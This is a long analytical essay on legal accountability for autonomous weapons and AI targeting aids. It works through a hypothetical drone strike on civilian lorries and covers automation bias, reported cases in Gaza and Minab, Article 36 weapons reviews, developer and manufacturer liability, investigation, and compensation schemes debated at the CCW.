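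The software influences that choice before the person makes it. An analyst sees the evidence the program has selected, under a label such as "launcher", and may never see the school timetable or old photograph that would have raised doubts. And if a headquarters receives two hundred proposed targets a day instead of ten, the same staff can give each one only a twentieth of the attention.

Automation bias, the habit of trusting the machine, makes this worse. An analyst may follow the program's advice when other evidence contradicts it, or miss something because the program raised no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for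 students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Students are not targeting officers, but trained crews have made similar mistakes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the US Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

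Training can help, though apparently not if it is brief. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A one-hour briefing on a new targeting program could therefore leave officers more confident in it than they should be.

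In the lorry case, the protection that human approval gives civilians depends on how many mistakes the operator catches. Suppose the drones had sent every suspected launcher to an operator for approval. An operator who caught nine out of ten mistakes would cut the chance of hitting at least one civilian lorry from 55% to about 8%. One who caught only one in ten would reduce it only to 52%, although a human would have formally approved every strike in both cases.

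The December draft recommended measures against automation bias, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to bias. Another safeguard was more relevant to decision support. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that it would have required armies to have a person check each target an AI system picked out before striking it. The American and Russian delegations had this requirement removed in closed talks on the last day.

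Most decision-support systems fall outside the CCW's definition because a person intervenes between the recommendation and the strike, but there may be exceptions. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari points out that the adopted definition depends on what a system is *capable* of doing. A program that analyses sensor data could therefore count as a component of an autonomous weapon because it can feed data to one, and might then need a legal review. Sari finds it unclear whether delegates intended this.

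### Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza made decision-support systems a public issue. The Israeli military has said publicly that it uses a system called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly, and it acknowledges that a second system, Lavender, exists. It says that people make the decisions and must check each target against international humanitarian law.

The dispute is mainly about what Lavender does and how carefully officers check it. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mostly junior ones. According to the officers, the army approved the list for use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly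 to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

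These accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders lack the records to settle the matter. Some of the disagreement may be about words, since a database that ranks people by their connections can work as a list of suspects if officers treat it as one. The claim that officers spent 20 seconds on each person matters most for responsibility. If it is true and typical, an officer could approve 180 people as targets in an hour. If 10% of the entries were wrong, about 18 of them would not be militants.

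Even if every claim by the officers is correct, software would explain only part of the harm. A machine did not decide that 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable. If commanders did, they are responsible for that decision in the ordinary way, and an inquiry focused on the algorithm might miss the more serious decision.

### Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The American military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

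The cause of the strike on the school is less certain. Newsweek describes press reports, citing American officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

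The explanations officials have offered point to different people. If the school was in a target file that nobody had updated, the fault may lie with whoever maintained the file, and the strike could have happened without any AI. Outdated records contributed to a similar error in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had misidentified the building, and the databases meant to catch the mistake listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. If someone did warn that the Minab target was a school, responsibility would depend on who received the warning and what they did with it.

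AI could still have contributed by increasing the pace of attacks. When a program turns old records into a thousand proposed strikes, people have less time to notice that one record is out of date. The law requires attackers to do everything *feasible* to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time available. A crew facing an incoming missile may have only seconds, but a school building does not move. An army that chose to attack fixed sites at that speed would find it hard to argue that it had no time to look at a recent image.

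### Does a human approval solve the problem?

Human approval does make some legal questions easier. The officer who approves a strike knows which building or person the weapon will hit, unlike the commander in the lorry case. The attack is clearly a human act, and attributing it to the state is straightforward.

Proving a crime can be as difficult as before. If the officer honestly believed that the building was a barracks, the officer made a mistake of fact, as did the commander whose drone misidentified a lorry as a launcher. The software strengthens this defence, because the officer can show that it labelled the building a barracks.

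Without further evidence, an officer who approves a name from a list that is 90% accurate accepts a one-in-ten chance that this particular person is a civilian, whereas a commander launching drones accepts a risk spread over a whole mission. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't say how much doubt is enough. Although few lawyers would demand certainty in war, an unchecked one-in-ten chance seems hard to reconcile with the rule when a few more minutes of work would reduce it. Where a court accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state, an officer who knew the error rate and skipped the check would be at real risk of conviction.

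That officer may also be the least powerful person involved. Someone else bought the program and decided that 90% was good enough, and a senior commander set the number of approvals expected each day. With an autonomous weapon, an inquiry has to look for those people because nobody chose the target, but with decision support it can stop at the officer who signed the order. This makes the accountability gap harder to see and Elish's "moral crumple zone" more likely.

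An approval step could also give armies a way around future rules. If a treaty placed strict duties on autonomous weapons and none on decision support, an army could add an "approve" button, give its operator three seconds to press it, and argue that the treaty no longer applied. The definition adopted in September partly guards against this because, as the chair put on record, it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If the army can switch the button off and let the system continue alone, the system arguably still counts as an autonomous weapon, but it probably does not if the button is a fixed part of the design, however little time the operator has to review the target.

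## What responsibility do designers, reviewers and manufacturers bear?

In the lorry case, the commander and the operator used drones that other people had designed, tested, approved and bought. Some of those people may have caused the strike through decisions they made months before the launch. At these earlier stages, international law places most duties on the state, few on the individuals who make the decisions, and almost none on the manufacturer.

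### Seven decisions before the launch

Suppose a private company built the drones and updated their software between the summer tests and the winter mission.

| Stage | A decision that could lead to the strike | Who takes it | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ask for drones that recognise launchers, without mentioning weather | Procurement official | The state's duty to review the weapon already applies |
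| Training data | Train the software mostly on summer images | Company engineer | None specific to weapons; the contract may set one |
| Testing | Accept a 2% error rate from summer tests | Test officer | No treaty rule on method, but the state needs sound results for its review |
| Legal review | Approve the drones without limiting them to snow-free ground | Government lawyer | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the state |
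| Purchase | Rely on the maker's own figures | Minister or senior official | The buying state must conduct its own review |
| Software update | Install a new version without repeating the tests | Company engineer and army programme manager | A fresh review if the change is big enough |
| Operator training | Leave snow out of the course | Training officer | The state must teach IHL; whether that includes a weapon's technical limits is unsettled |

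Each decision can look reasonable given the one before it. The engineer used summer images because the specification didn't mention snow, the test officer had no winter standard to test against, and the lawyer approved what the test report showed. The specification was the easiest place to prevent the strike. One line requiring the drones to work in snow would have given the company a contractual reason to collect winter images, and the army a reason to check.

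Engineers have the fewest legal duties of the people listed in the table. The European Union's AI Act regulates training data for software that screens job applicants, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

If the drones came from abroad, the exporting state has duties too. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to authorise a sale if they know the buyer would use the weapons to attack civilians, and requires them to assess the risk of serious violations of IHL. A 2% error rate would probably not stop a sale on either ground.

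### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually check first whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. The drones in the lorry case carry an ordinary warhead, so the only difficult question is whether their users can direct them at a military objective.

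When reviewers assess an artillery shell, they can look at accuracy and blast radius and leave the choice of target to the gunners. The drones do part of the gunners' job, so reviewers also have to judge how well the drones recognise launchers, in what conditions, and under what limits set by the user. Since the article refers to "some" circumstances as well as all, approval can be conditional. A careful reviewer could have approved the drones only for snow-free ground and put that limit in the manual.

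According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a state need only consider a weapon's normal or expected use and doesn't have to foresee every misuse. Reviewers can therefore ignore the possibility that an officer will deliberately send the drones to a village. But if the army expects to fight in winter, they need to consider how snow affects the drones.

The duty to review weapons binds the Protocol's more than 170 parties, but researchers have usually been able to identify no more than about twenty states with a regular review procedure. One of these is the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol and has reviewed its weapons since 1974. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September 2026, Ukraine's delegate told the GGE that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures, while some parties have none. Ukraine described reviews as an emerging standard that a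 CCW text could help to develop.

The true number of reviewing states may be higher, because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish a review or reveal that one took place. This secrecy also makes the duty hard to enforce. A state that skips the review breaches the Protocol even if nobody has died, but other governments will rarely find out. A lawyer who signs a careless review answers only to an employer, often a ministry that wants the weapon in service.

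### Weapons that change after approval

Suppose the company's update helps the drones find camouflaged launchers by accepting weaker evidence. The drones will then also tend to mistake more lorries for launchers. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of at least one wrongful strike among the 40 lorries rises from 55% to 80%. The army's approval would also rest on tests of software that the drones no longer run.

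To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, testers would have to show the drones 149 lorries and record no errors. They would need another 149 in snow and another 149 at night, and would have to start again whenever an update changed how the drones recognise targets. An army that receives updates every month therefore has a reason to class most of them as minor, to avoid retesting.

States therefore argued about how large a change to a weapon should trigger a new review. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS recommended a new review for modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, called for deleting "significant" as too permissive. In September, Britain preferred "material" to "substantial" because lawyers who conduct reviews already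 use that standard, and the chair put "material" in his next draft.

Any such threshold fails if reviewers apply it to each update separately. Four updates that each add half a percentage point would raise the error rate from 2% to 4%, but each might pass as immaterial. Reviewers can avoid this problem by comparing each version with the last one they approved, however many updates ago that was.

Some delegations wanted to drop the provision on modified weapons, while Ukraine defended it as a safeguard against misuse. The adopted report omits it, but parties to the Protocol may still have to review modified weapons, since a weapon that has changed enough is arguably a new weapon under Article 36.

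Weapons that keep learning during a mission are even harder to approve. Lundgren and Wood think that a system that learns in real time and alters its own program almost certainly couldn't undergo the testing and verification that armies need before fielding it. An army can avoid that problem by freezing the software before each mission, but it still faces the usual problem of software updates.

If a network's components change from one strike to the next, as Sari describes on EJIL: Talk!, a lawyer could review every component without ever reviewing the combination that hit the lorry.

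### "In addition to their legal obligations"

Box IV of the December draft contained its life-cycle measures, which included legal reviews, testing, training, and steps against bias. Under the box's opening line, states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations".

That phrase can be read as a harmless assurance that existing duties remain. It can also be read as implying that nothing on the list is itself a legal duty, which is wrong because Additional Protocol I requires its parties to conduct reviews. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch both asked for the phrase to be deleted. Both also wanted a treaty to make the whole list binding, and Human Rights Watch objected to explicitly giving these provisions less weight than the rest of the text.

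By September, the chair had separated reviews from the other measures and written that states "must" conduct them in accordance with their obligations under international law. A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security welcomed this because most states have such an obligation. Britain saw particular value in the paragraph's other sentence, which encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily.

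Türkiye reads "must" as creating no new duty for states that are not party to the Protocol, but the stronger verb removes the suggestion that reviews are optional for all states.

The debate on testing was closest to the facts of the lorry case. The ICRC had urged states to keep the July draft's requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". A later version omitted "variable", and the Utrecht speaker warned that this would allow tests in a limited range of environments that didn't reflect actual use. Testing in summer for a winter campaign would be an example. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the text to specify *realistic* simulations, while Britain wanted simulations only where necessary, because an army may be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways. Stop Killer Robots doubted that simulations could do more than indicate how simpler,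 deterministic weapons will behave.

On 3 September the chair made another small change to the draft, which now required only that people *can* understand a weapon. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he considered it difficult to ensure that they actually do. A state could meet the new requirement by providing an excellent manual, even if the commander never read it.

The December draft also recommended measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". People usually associate bias with prejudice against groups, and Stop Killer Robots warned that biased weapons would reproduce racism and sexism. A collection of images with no snow is also biased, and in the lorry case that bias could have killed nine people. Ukraine wanted the draft to say "must" instead of "should", arguing that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law already requires. That argument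 works for officers who plan an attack and know about the bias, but it is less convincing for an engineer who chose the images two years earlier, because the duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide on attacks.

### Could a programmer be guilty of a war crime?

A speaker for IHLYI, a youth organisation concerned with humanitarian law, reminded the GGE that the label "private sector" can hide the individuals who design, program and test these weapons, and who may themselves be responsible under international law. Ukraine suggested that the paragraph on individual accountability could mention development and acquisition, but thought this unnecessary because the paragraph on reviews covered them. That paragraph doesn't really cover individual accountability at those stages, since a state can complete its review without holding any engineer to account.

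Deliberate sabotage is the simplest case. If an engineer secretly programmed the drones to treat civilian lorries as launchers, and the commander launched them in good faith, the engineer could be guilty as a perpetrator. The Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one.

The defence would probably argue that the engineer's work had no link to an armed conflict. A war crime must take place in the context of a conflict and be associated with it, but the engineer may have written the code in peacetime and in another country. The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack identified this in 2014 as one of the main obstacles to prosecuting developers. The prosecution could reply that the attack happened during the conflict and that the code was the means of carrying it out, just as a bomb-maker can still be charged with murder if the bomb explodes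 a year after he sets the timer.

An engineer who acted honestly is much harder to convict. Conviction usually requires proof of knowledge, and the passage of time weakens that evidence, although it does not itself prevent a conviction. The engineer who chose summer images to train the drones' software may not have known which army would buy the drones or where it would use them, and colleagues may have retrained the software several times since.

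Prosecutors have had more success charging suppliers with aiding and abetting. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, after finding that they knew the SS was using it to kill people. It acquitted the firm's technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the supply. Dutch courts later convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. The nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be an executive who kept updating an army's drones after learning that it was using them against villagers. Drosihn's acquittal is a useful precedent for engineers, who may know a weapon's faults better than anyone but have no say in who buys it.

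At the ICC, an accomplice must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Other international tribunals have generally required only knowledge, so an executive who knowingly assisted a crime just to keep a customer might be guilty by their standard but not by the ICC's. Aiding and abetting also requires a crime by someone else. If the commander in the lorry case made an honest mistake, there was no war crime for the engineer to assist.

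### Companies

The ICC can't try a company, because its statute gives it jurisdiction only over natural persons. France proposed extending that jurisdiction to companies during the 1998 negotiations, but states could not agree. The ICC's prosecutor could charge a chief executive, and some national courts, including French and Dutch ones, can convict the company itself.

Victims could also sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Because weapons are meant to kill, the families would have to show that the defect lay in mistaking a lorry for a launcher. The EU's revised directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can hold manufacturers liable for defects introduced by their updates. Whether and how courts will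 apply it to weapons is unknown.

In the United States, military manufacturers have a defence that the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

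The condition about specifications is poorly suited to trained software. Nobody specifies how such software distinguishes a lorry from a launcher, because it learns the distinction from its training images. If the army in the lorry case asked only for 98% accuracy, it arguably never approved the feature that failed in snow. The duty to warn is more useful, because a company that knew the software failed in snow would keep the defence only if it told the army, and the warning would be evidence of what the army knew.

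But people harmed by a weapon face another obstacle. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the American government and the companies that helped build the warship's Aegis air defence system, alleging that the system was defective. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, even when it does so by mistake. On that reasoning, the families of the nine people in the lorry would lose in an American court even if they could prove that the software was defective.

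The army is better placed to make the company pay. It can require in the contract that the drones work in winter, withhold payment until they do, and make the company bear the cost of mistakes. Governments sometimes take on that cost themselves. American law, for example, allows the Pentagon to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks.

### Sharing responsibility

The philosopher Miller (2025) argues that unpredictable weapons need not leave a gap in *moral* responsibility. If leaders deploy such a weapon when they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable, they are responsible for the unjust deaths that result. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller calls this collective responsibility, meaning that individuals are jointly responsible. One of his examples is a weapon that mistakes a civilian vehicle for an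 enemy one when no human can intervene. He also argues that institutional roles give people new moral duties, so a test officer who takes the job acquires a duty to people on a distant road whom the weapon might hit.

Political theorists object to this kind of sharing because, when many people contribute to a bad result, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for it. Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. In the lorry case, the engineer may have known only that the images were taken in summer, the test officer only that the tests were run in summer, and the planners only that the campaign would be in winter. If so, nobody had all the information needed to see that the launch was dangerous. Miller can answer that someone *should* have put it together, but this helps only if doing so was somebody's job.

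In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients set out which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The directive would record what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that they stop paying attention. Commanders would first get to know the system through trials and simulations, with fast systems slowed down and slow ones sped up to a human pace. People with the proper authority would then choose the permitted actions, with expert advice and without time pressure. After an incident, lawyers could compare what the weapon did with what those people had agreed.

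A directive for the drones would have had to state the conditions in which the army trusted them. The planners would have had to either address snow or leave an obvious gap, and a commander who signed a directive with that gap could hardly claim not to have known about it.

The medical analogy is limited because patients accept risks to their own bodies, whereas a commander would be accepting risks on behalf of lorry drivers who had not agreed to them. A doctor can also recognise a situation the patient had not anticipated, while a drone would carry on. Devitt accepts that a directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves the legal form to lawyers.

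A directive with a dozen signatures could also recreate the problem of many hands, because each signatory might rely on the other eleven. The army could reduce this risk by having each person sign for a specific fact, such as the weather conditions during testing, and one senior officer sign for the whole directive.

Many legal systems already let a victim recover full compensation from any one of several wrongdoers who caused the same harm, so sharing responsibility does not dilute it. The wrongdoer who pays must then pursue the others for their shares. If states removed the immunities that protect armies and their contractors, the families could claim the full amount from the company, which would then have to settle with the army which of them should have anticipated snow.

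## How would a violation be investigated and victims compensated?

Somebody has to establish why the drone attacked the lorry before the army and the company can argue over who pays compensation for the nine deaths. States have a duty to investigate some attacks, but that duty is clearest for deliberate crimes, and this attack looks like a mistake.

### The duties

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require every party to search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Parties must also take the "measures necessary for the suppression" of lesser violations. Such measures can include discipline, retraining or new orders. Additional Protocol I also obliges commanders to report breaches by their forces. Under customary law, states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces.

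An attack on civilians is a grave breach only if it is wilful, but a government can hardly know whether it was wilful until someone has investigated. An apparent mistake is therefore a weak basis for arguing that the government has no duty to look for suspects. Guidelines that the ICRC and the Geneva Academy published in 2019 recommend a criminal investigation where there are grounds to suspect a war crime, and an administrative one for other possible violations.

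Human rights law is more demanding. The European Court of Human Rights expects an investigation to be independent, prompt, capable of determining whether the killing was lawful, and open enough for relatives to follow. In 2009 a German colonel in Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed dozens of people, many of them civilians, including two sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors closed the case because the colonel had believed that only insurgents were there. In 2021 the European Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate and had met it, partly because the prosecutors had radio recordings and thermal images from the aircraft, which no suspect could have altered. The United States and some other countries deny that human rights treaties govern their military operations abroad.

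### Noticing that something went wrong

An investigation usually starts with a report from the unit involved, a complaint from relatives, or a news story. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until the *New York Times* reconstructed the targeted driver's day from security camera footage and interviews. The Pentagon then admitted the mistake, but an Air Force review found no violation of the law of war, and nobody was punished.

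In the lorry case, the army might not notice its error. The drone classified the lorry as a rocket launcher, so a log that recorded only classifications would list the strike as a success. If the drone sent back no pictures, the first evidence of the mistake would have to come from the other side of the front line.

According to the United Nations transcript, Chile's delegate told the GGE on 2 September 2026 that internal mechanisms should be part of continuous safeguards rather than purely reactive. An army could do this by having someone check a sample of strike images after every mission, whether or not anyone had complained.

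### An inquiry into the lorry case

Suppose pictures of the burnt lorry reach the army, and it opens an inquiry. The investigators would need evidence from several places:

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission parameters | The area, period and type of target that the commander authorised | Army headquarters |
| Sensor data | What the drone detected, where and when | The drone's memory, or a ground station if the drone transmitted the data |
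| Software version and settings | Which program was running, and how strong a match it needed before attacking | The company and the army's programme office |
| Training images | Whether the software had learned from pictures of lorries in snow | The company |
| Test results | The error rate, and the weather in which testers measured it | The test centre and the company |
| Maintenance records | Whether a sensor was already faulty | Army technicians |
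| Messages between the operator, commander and test officer | What each of them knew and asked | Army networks, and perhaps private phones |
| Wreckage, weather records and witnesses | Who was in the lorry and what the conditions were | Local authorities, residents and the families |

The sensor data are the easiest to lose. If the drone explodes on impact, the data survive only if the drone transmitted them first, which enemy jamming may prevent. The software can also be lost if the company updates it without keeping a copy of the old version.

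Even ordinary video of a strike can go missing. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, set off a huge explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch defence ministry believed footage of the destruction had been lost, but found it ten years after the strike.

Kuwali's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* recommends comprehensive logs of a weapon's design, programming, testing and deployment, and of operational decisions. These logs would supply most of the evidence in the table, except what comes from witnesses and private phones. They would also need to record what people were told, because the commander's guilt may depend on a conversation with the test officer about snow.

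### What the software can reveal

Bo and colleagues expect the "black box" of AI to make incidents involving autonomous weapons difficult to interpret. But they also expect that digital logs and audits could help investigators trace conduct to particular people.

Investigators can run a saved program again, which they cannot do with a soldier's decision. With the same software, settings and sensor data, it should classify the lorry the same way, or very nearly. They can then change one thing at a time, such as by editing the snow out of the image, and see whether the program still identifies a launcher. They can also test it on other vehicles. If it mistook 20 out of 200 snow-covered lorries for launchers, when four were expected from the summer tests, snow would be the most likely cause.

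The reason for the classification is harder to recover. An image-recognition network typically contains millions of numerical weights, and no line of its code defines a launcher. Some methods highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. In 2016 the computer scientists Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They asked 27 students who had studied machine learning how the program worked. Twelve suspected that it relied on the snow before they saw the highlighted images, and 25 did afterwards.

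But the highlighting can mislead. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some popular methods produced much the same picture even after the researchers randomised the network's weights. Investigators should therefore treat a highlighted patch of snow as a lead and check it by changing the snow and running the program again.

If the original sensor data are gone, investigators might be able to show that the software often confuses snow-covered lorries with launchers, but not that snow caused this particular mistake.

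### Choice or malfunction?

To tell an unlawful choice from a malfunction, investigators would compare what people authorised, what the software was built to do and what the drone did. If someone had loaded a target profile that matched civilian lorries, the drone would have worked as instructed, and the inquiry should become a criminal one. A cracked sensor that sent false readings to the software would be a malfunction.

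The most likely explanation is that every component worked and the software misclassified the lorry, as the tests had shown it sometimes would. It would be misleading for the army to call this a malfunction, because it had accepted a 2% error rate before the launch.

An attack can also result from a setting that someone chose. Many recognition programs give each object a score, and the system acts only if the score is high enough. Suppose the drones normally needed a score of 0.95 to attack, but someone had lowered the threshold to 0.80 so that the drones would miss fewer launchers. The lorry scored 0.85, so the drone hit it because of that decision. Investigators could find the score in the sensor log, but they would need a record of changes to the settings to learn who had lowered the threshold and what that person knew about the risk to civilians.

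### Secrecy

The army and the company have legitimate reasons for secrecy. An enemy who learned that snow confused the drones could wait for snow, and a competitor could copy the company's training data. But the army and the company would also be withholding evidence about their own conduct.

An army can write a right of access into the contract, so that its investigators can obtain the training images and the exact software version without depending on the company's goodwill. It should not rely on the company to rerun its own program, because the company would then choose the tests. Independent experts with security clearance could run the tests instead and publish their conclusions without disclosing the code.

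Victims' relatives are in a much weaker position than the army because they have no contract with the company, have no security clearance, and may live in enemy territory. Findings can also take a long time to be published. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the school in Minab.

### Traceability and investigation in the CCW

The July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which would have helped with some of these problems. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to keep all four requirements and the accountability measures.

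The next morning, Türkiye's delegate argued that the law had still not settled which individual is criminally responsible when a system engages a target without human intervention. The chair replied that this difficulty was exactly why the text included terms such as traceability, according to the United Nations transcript.

The governments that resisted the terms had different reasons. China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", citing states' sovereign jurisdiction and differing military circumstances. India could work with "predictable" and "reliable", but said that "explainable" and "traceable" had no common interpretation and that nobody knew what they would require of designers. Yet in the same speech India proposed "proper tracing and record keeping" throughout a weapon's life cycle, to keep these weapons away from terrorists. Such tracing would show where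 a weapon is rather than why it attacked, but the proposal suggests that India did not object to record-keeping itself.

France supported the requirements but warned that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for systems that use machine learning. It suggested that such systems be "adequately" explainable. That seems right, since investigators can learn a great deal by rerunning a program even if nobody can fully explain it.

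Britain's delegate said that afternoon that "traceable", in technical usage, generally refers to reconstructing how an AI system produced an output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Britain thought the text would be clearer if it referred only to explainability (United Nations transcript, 2 September). The chair dropped explainability instead, and according to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report included neither term.

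The most practical proposal came from a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, who wanted to add a sentence to the paragraph on internal mechanisms under which states "should retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to recount and review how a system had functioned. Delegates could have accepted this without agreeing on what "traceable" means, and it would have given investigators something specific to request. The chair instead shortened the paragraph, removing even the word "investigation".

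Canada's preferred wording would have kept that word while restating the existing obligation to take the measures necessary to "prevent, investigate and respond appropriately" to alleged violations, without creating a duty to maintain particular mechanisms. This would have partly met the American objection that the paragraph turned good practice into law. It would probably not have satisfied Russia, which regarded the whole subject as an internal affair. Ukraine argued, against Russia, that the duty is customary law and not exclusively a matter of a state's internal jurisdiction.

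### Routes to compensation

Even a thorough investigation does not guarantee compensation for victims' families. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict must pay compensation for violating the law "if the case demands", but governments have traditionally settled such claims between themselves. Reparation can also mean restoring what was lost or apologizing.

Investigating a violation and compensating victims can take decades. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 over its invasion and the abuses that followed. The court found Uganda responsible in 2005 and in 2022 awarded $325 million, of which $225 million was for harm to people. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. So much evidence was missing that the judges estimated overall sums instead of adding up individual losses.

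The state that launched the drones usually has immunity in the courts of the families' own country, so the families would have to try that state's courts. Relatives of people killed in the 2009 Kunduz strike sued in Germany, but in 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected their claims, holding that the German law on officials' liability did not cover combat operations abroad. American law also excludes most claims arising from combat. At the GGE, the youth organisation IHLYI called for national rules that would make it easier for victims to claim full reparation in civil courts (United Nations transcript, 2 September).

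Armies often make voluntary *ex gratia* payments instead, without admitting liability. Germany gave the Kunduz families $5,000 each. After the attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in 2015, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. At that rate, an army would pay about $54,000 for the nine deaths in the lorry case. Such payments can arrive quickly and require no proof of a breach. But the army decides who gets them and how much, and it doesn't have to explain what happened.

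A claims commission can handle many cases together. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable and set up a commission funded from Iraqi oil revenue. It paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants and finished in 2022. Many individuals received fixed sums on fairly simple evidence. A similar body could compensate the families in the lorry case without examining the drone's software. But Iraq had lost the war, and the Security Council could take its money. In December 2025 more than thirty states signed a convention to create a claims commission for Ukraine, without settling how to fund its awards.

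### War torts

In 2016, Rebecca Crootof proposed extending tort law, which requires compensation for civil wrongs, to "war torts". A state would have to pay for serious violations of IHL by its autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault. Her proposal begins with cases in which an autonomous weapon sinks a cruise ship or destroys a village although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody can be punished under criminal law. People could still be prosecuted for war crimes, just as a drunk driver can both go to prison and owe damages.

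The 2016 version might not help the lorry families, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake violates IHL. Crootof's broader 2022 version avoids that dispute because it also covers lawful attacks.

Crootof expects the cost of compensation to make states more careful, but that depends on the amount paid per death. In the lorry case, the army could expect 0.8 mistaken strikes per mission and, with two people in each lorry, 1.6 deaths. At $6,000 per death, that comes to $9,600, which may be less than the price of one drone. At $1 million per death, it comes to $1.6 million, and winter tests look cheap by comparison. However, governments would set the amount, and fewer of them would join if it were higher.

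Liability without fault could also encourage a defender to endanger civilians, for example by parking its launchers among civilian lorries, because the attacker would have to pay for any mistakes. States could reduce this incentive by making the defender reimburse part of the compensation, while still paying victims' families in full.

Families would no longer need the army's test results to claim compensation, so the army would have less reason to hide them. But it would have more reason to deny that the drone was its own. A rule that counted missing logs against the army would discourage such denials. Someone would still have to investigate the cause, because payment alone would not prevent another mistake.

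The largest obstacle is political. A government would have to compensate enemy civilians during a war, sometimes for attacks that it considered lawful, and the states that fight most would usually pay most. In the CCW, any one of those states could block the scheme. Armies sometimes make *ex gratia* payments without admitting a breach, but so far they have kept the power to decide when to pay.

### Reed's imputed accountability

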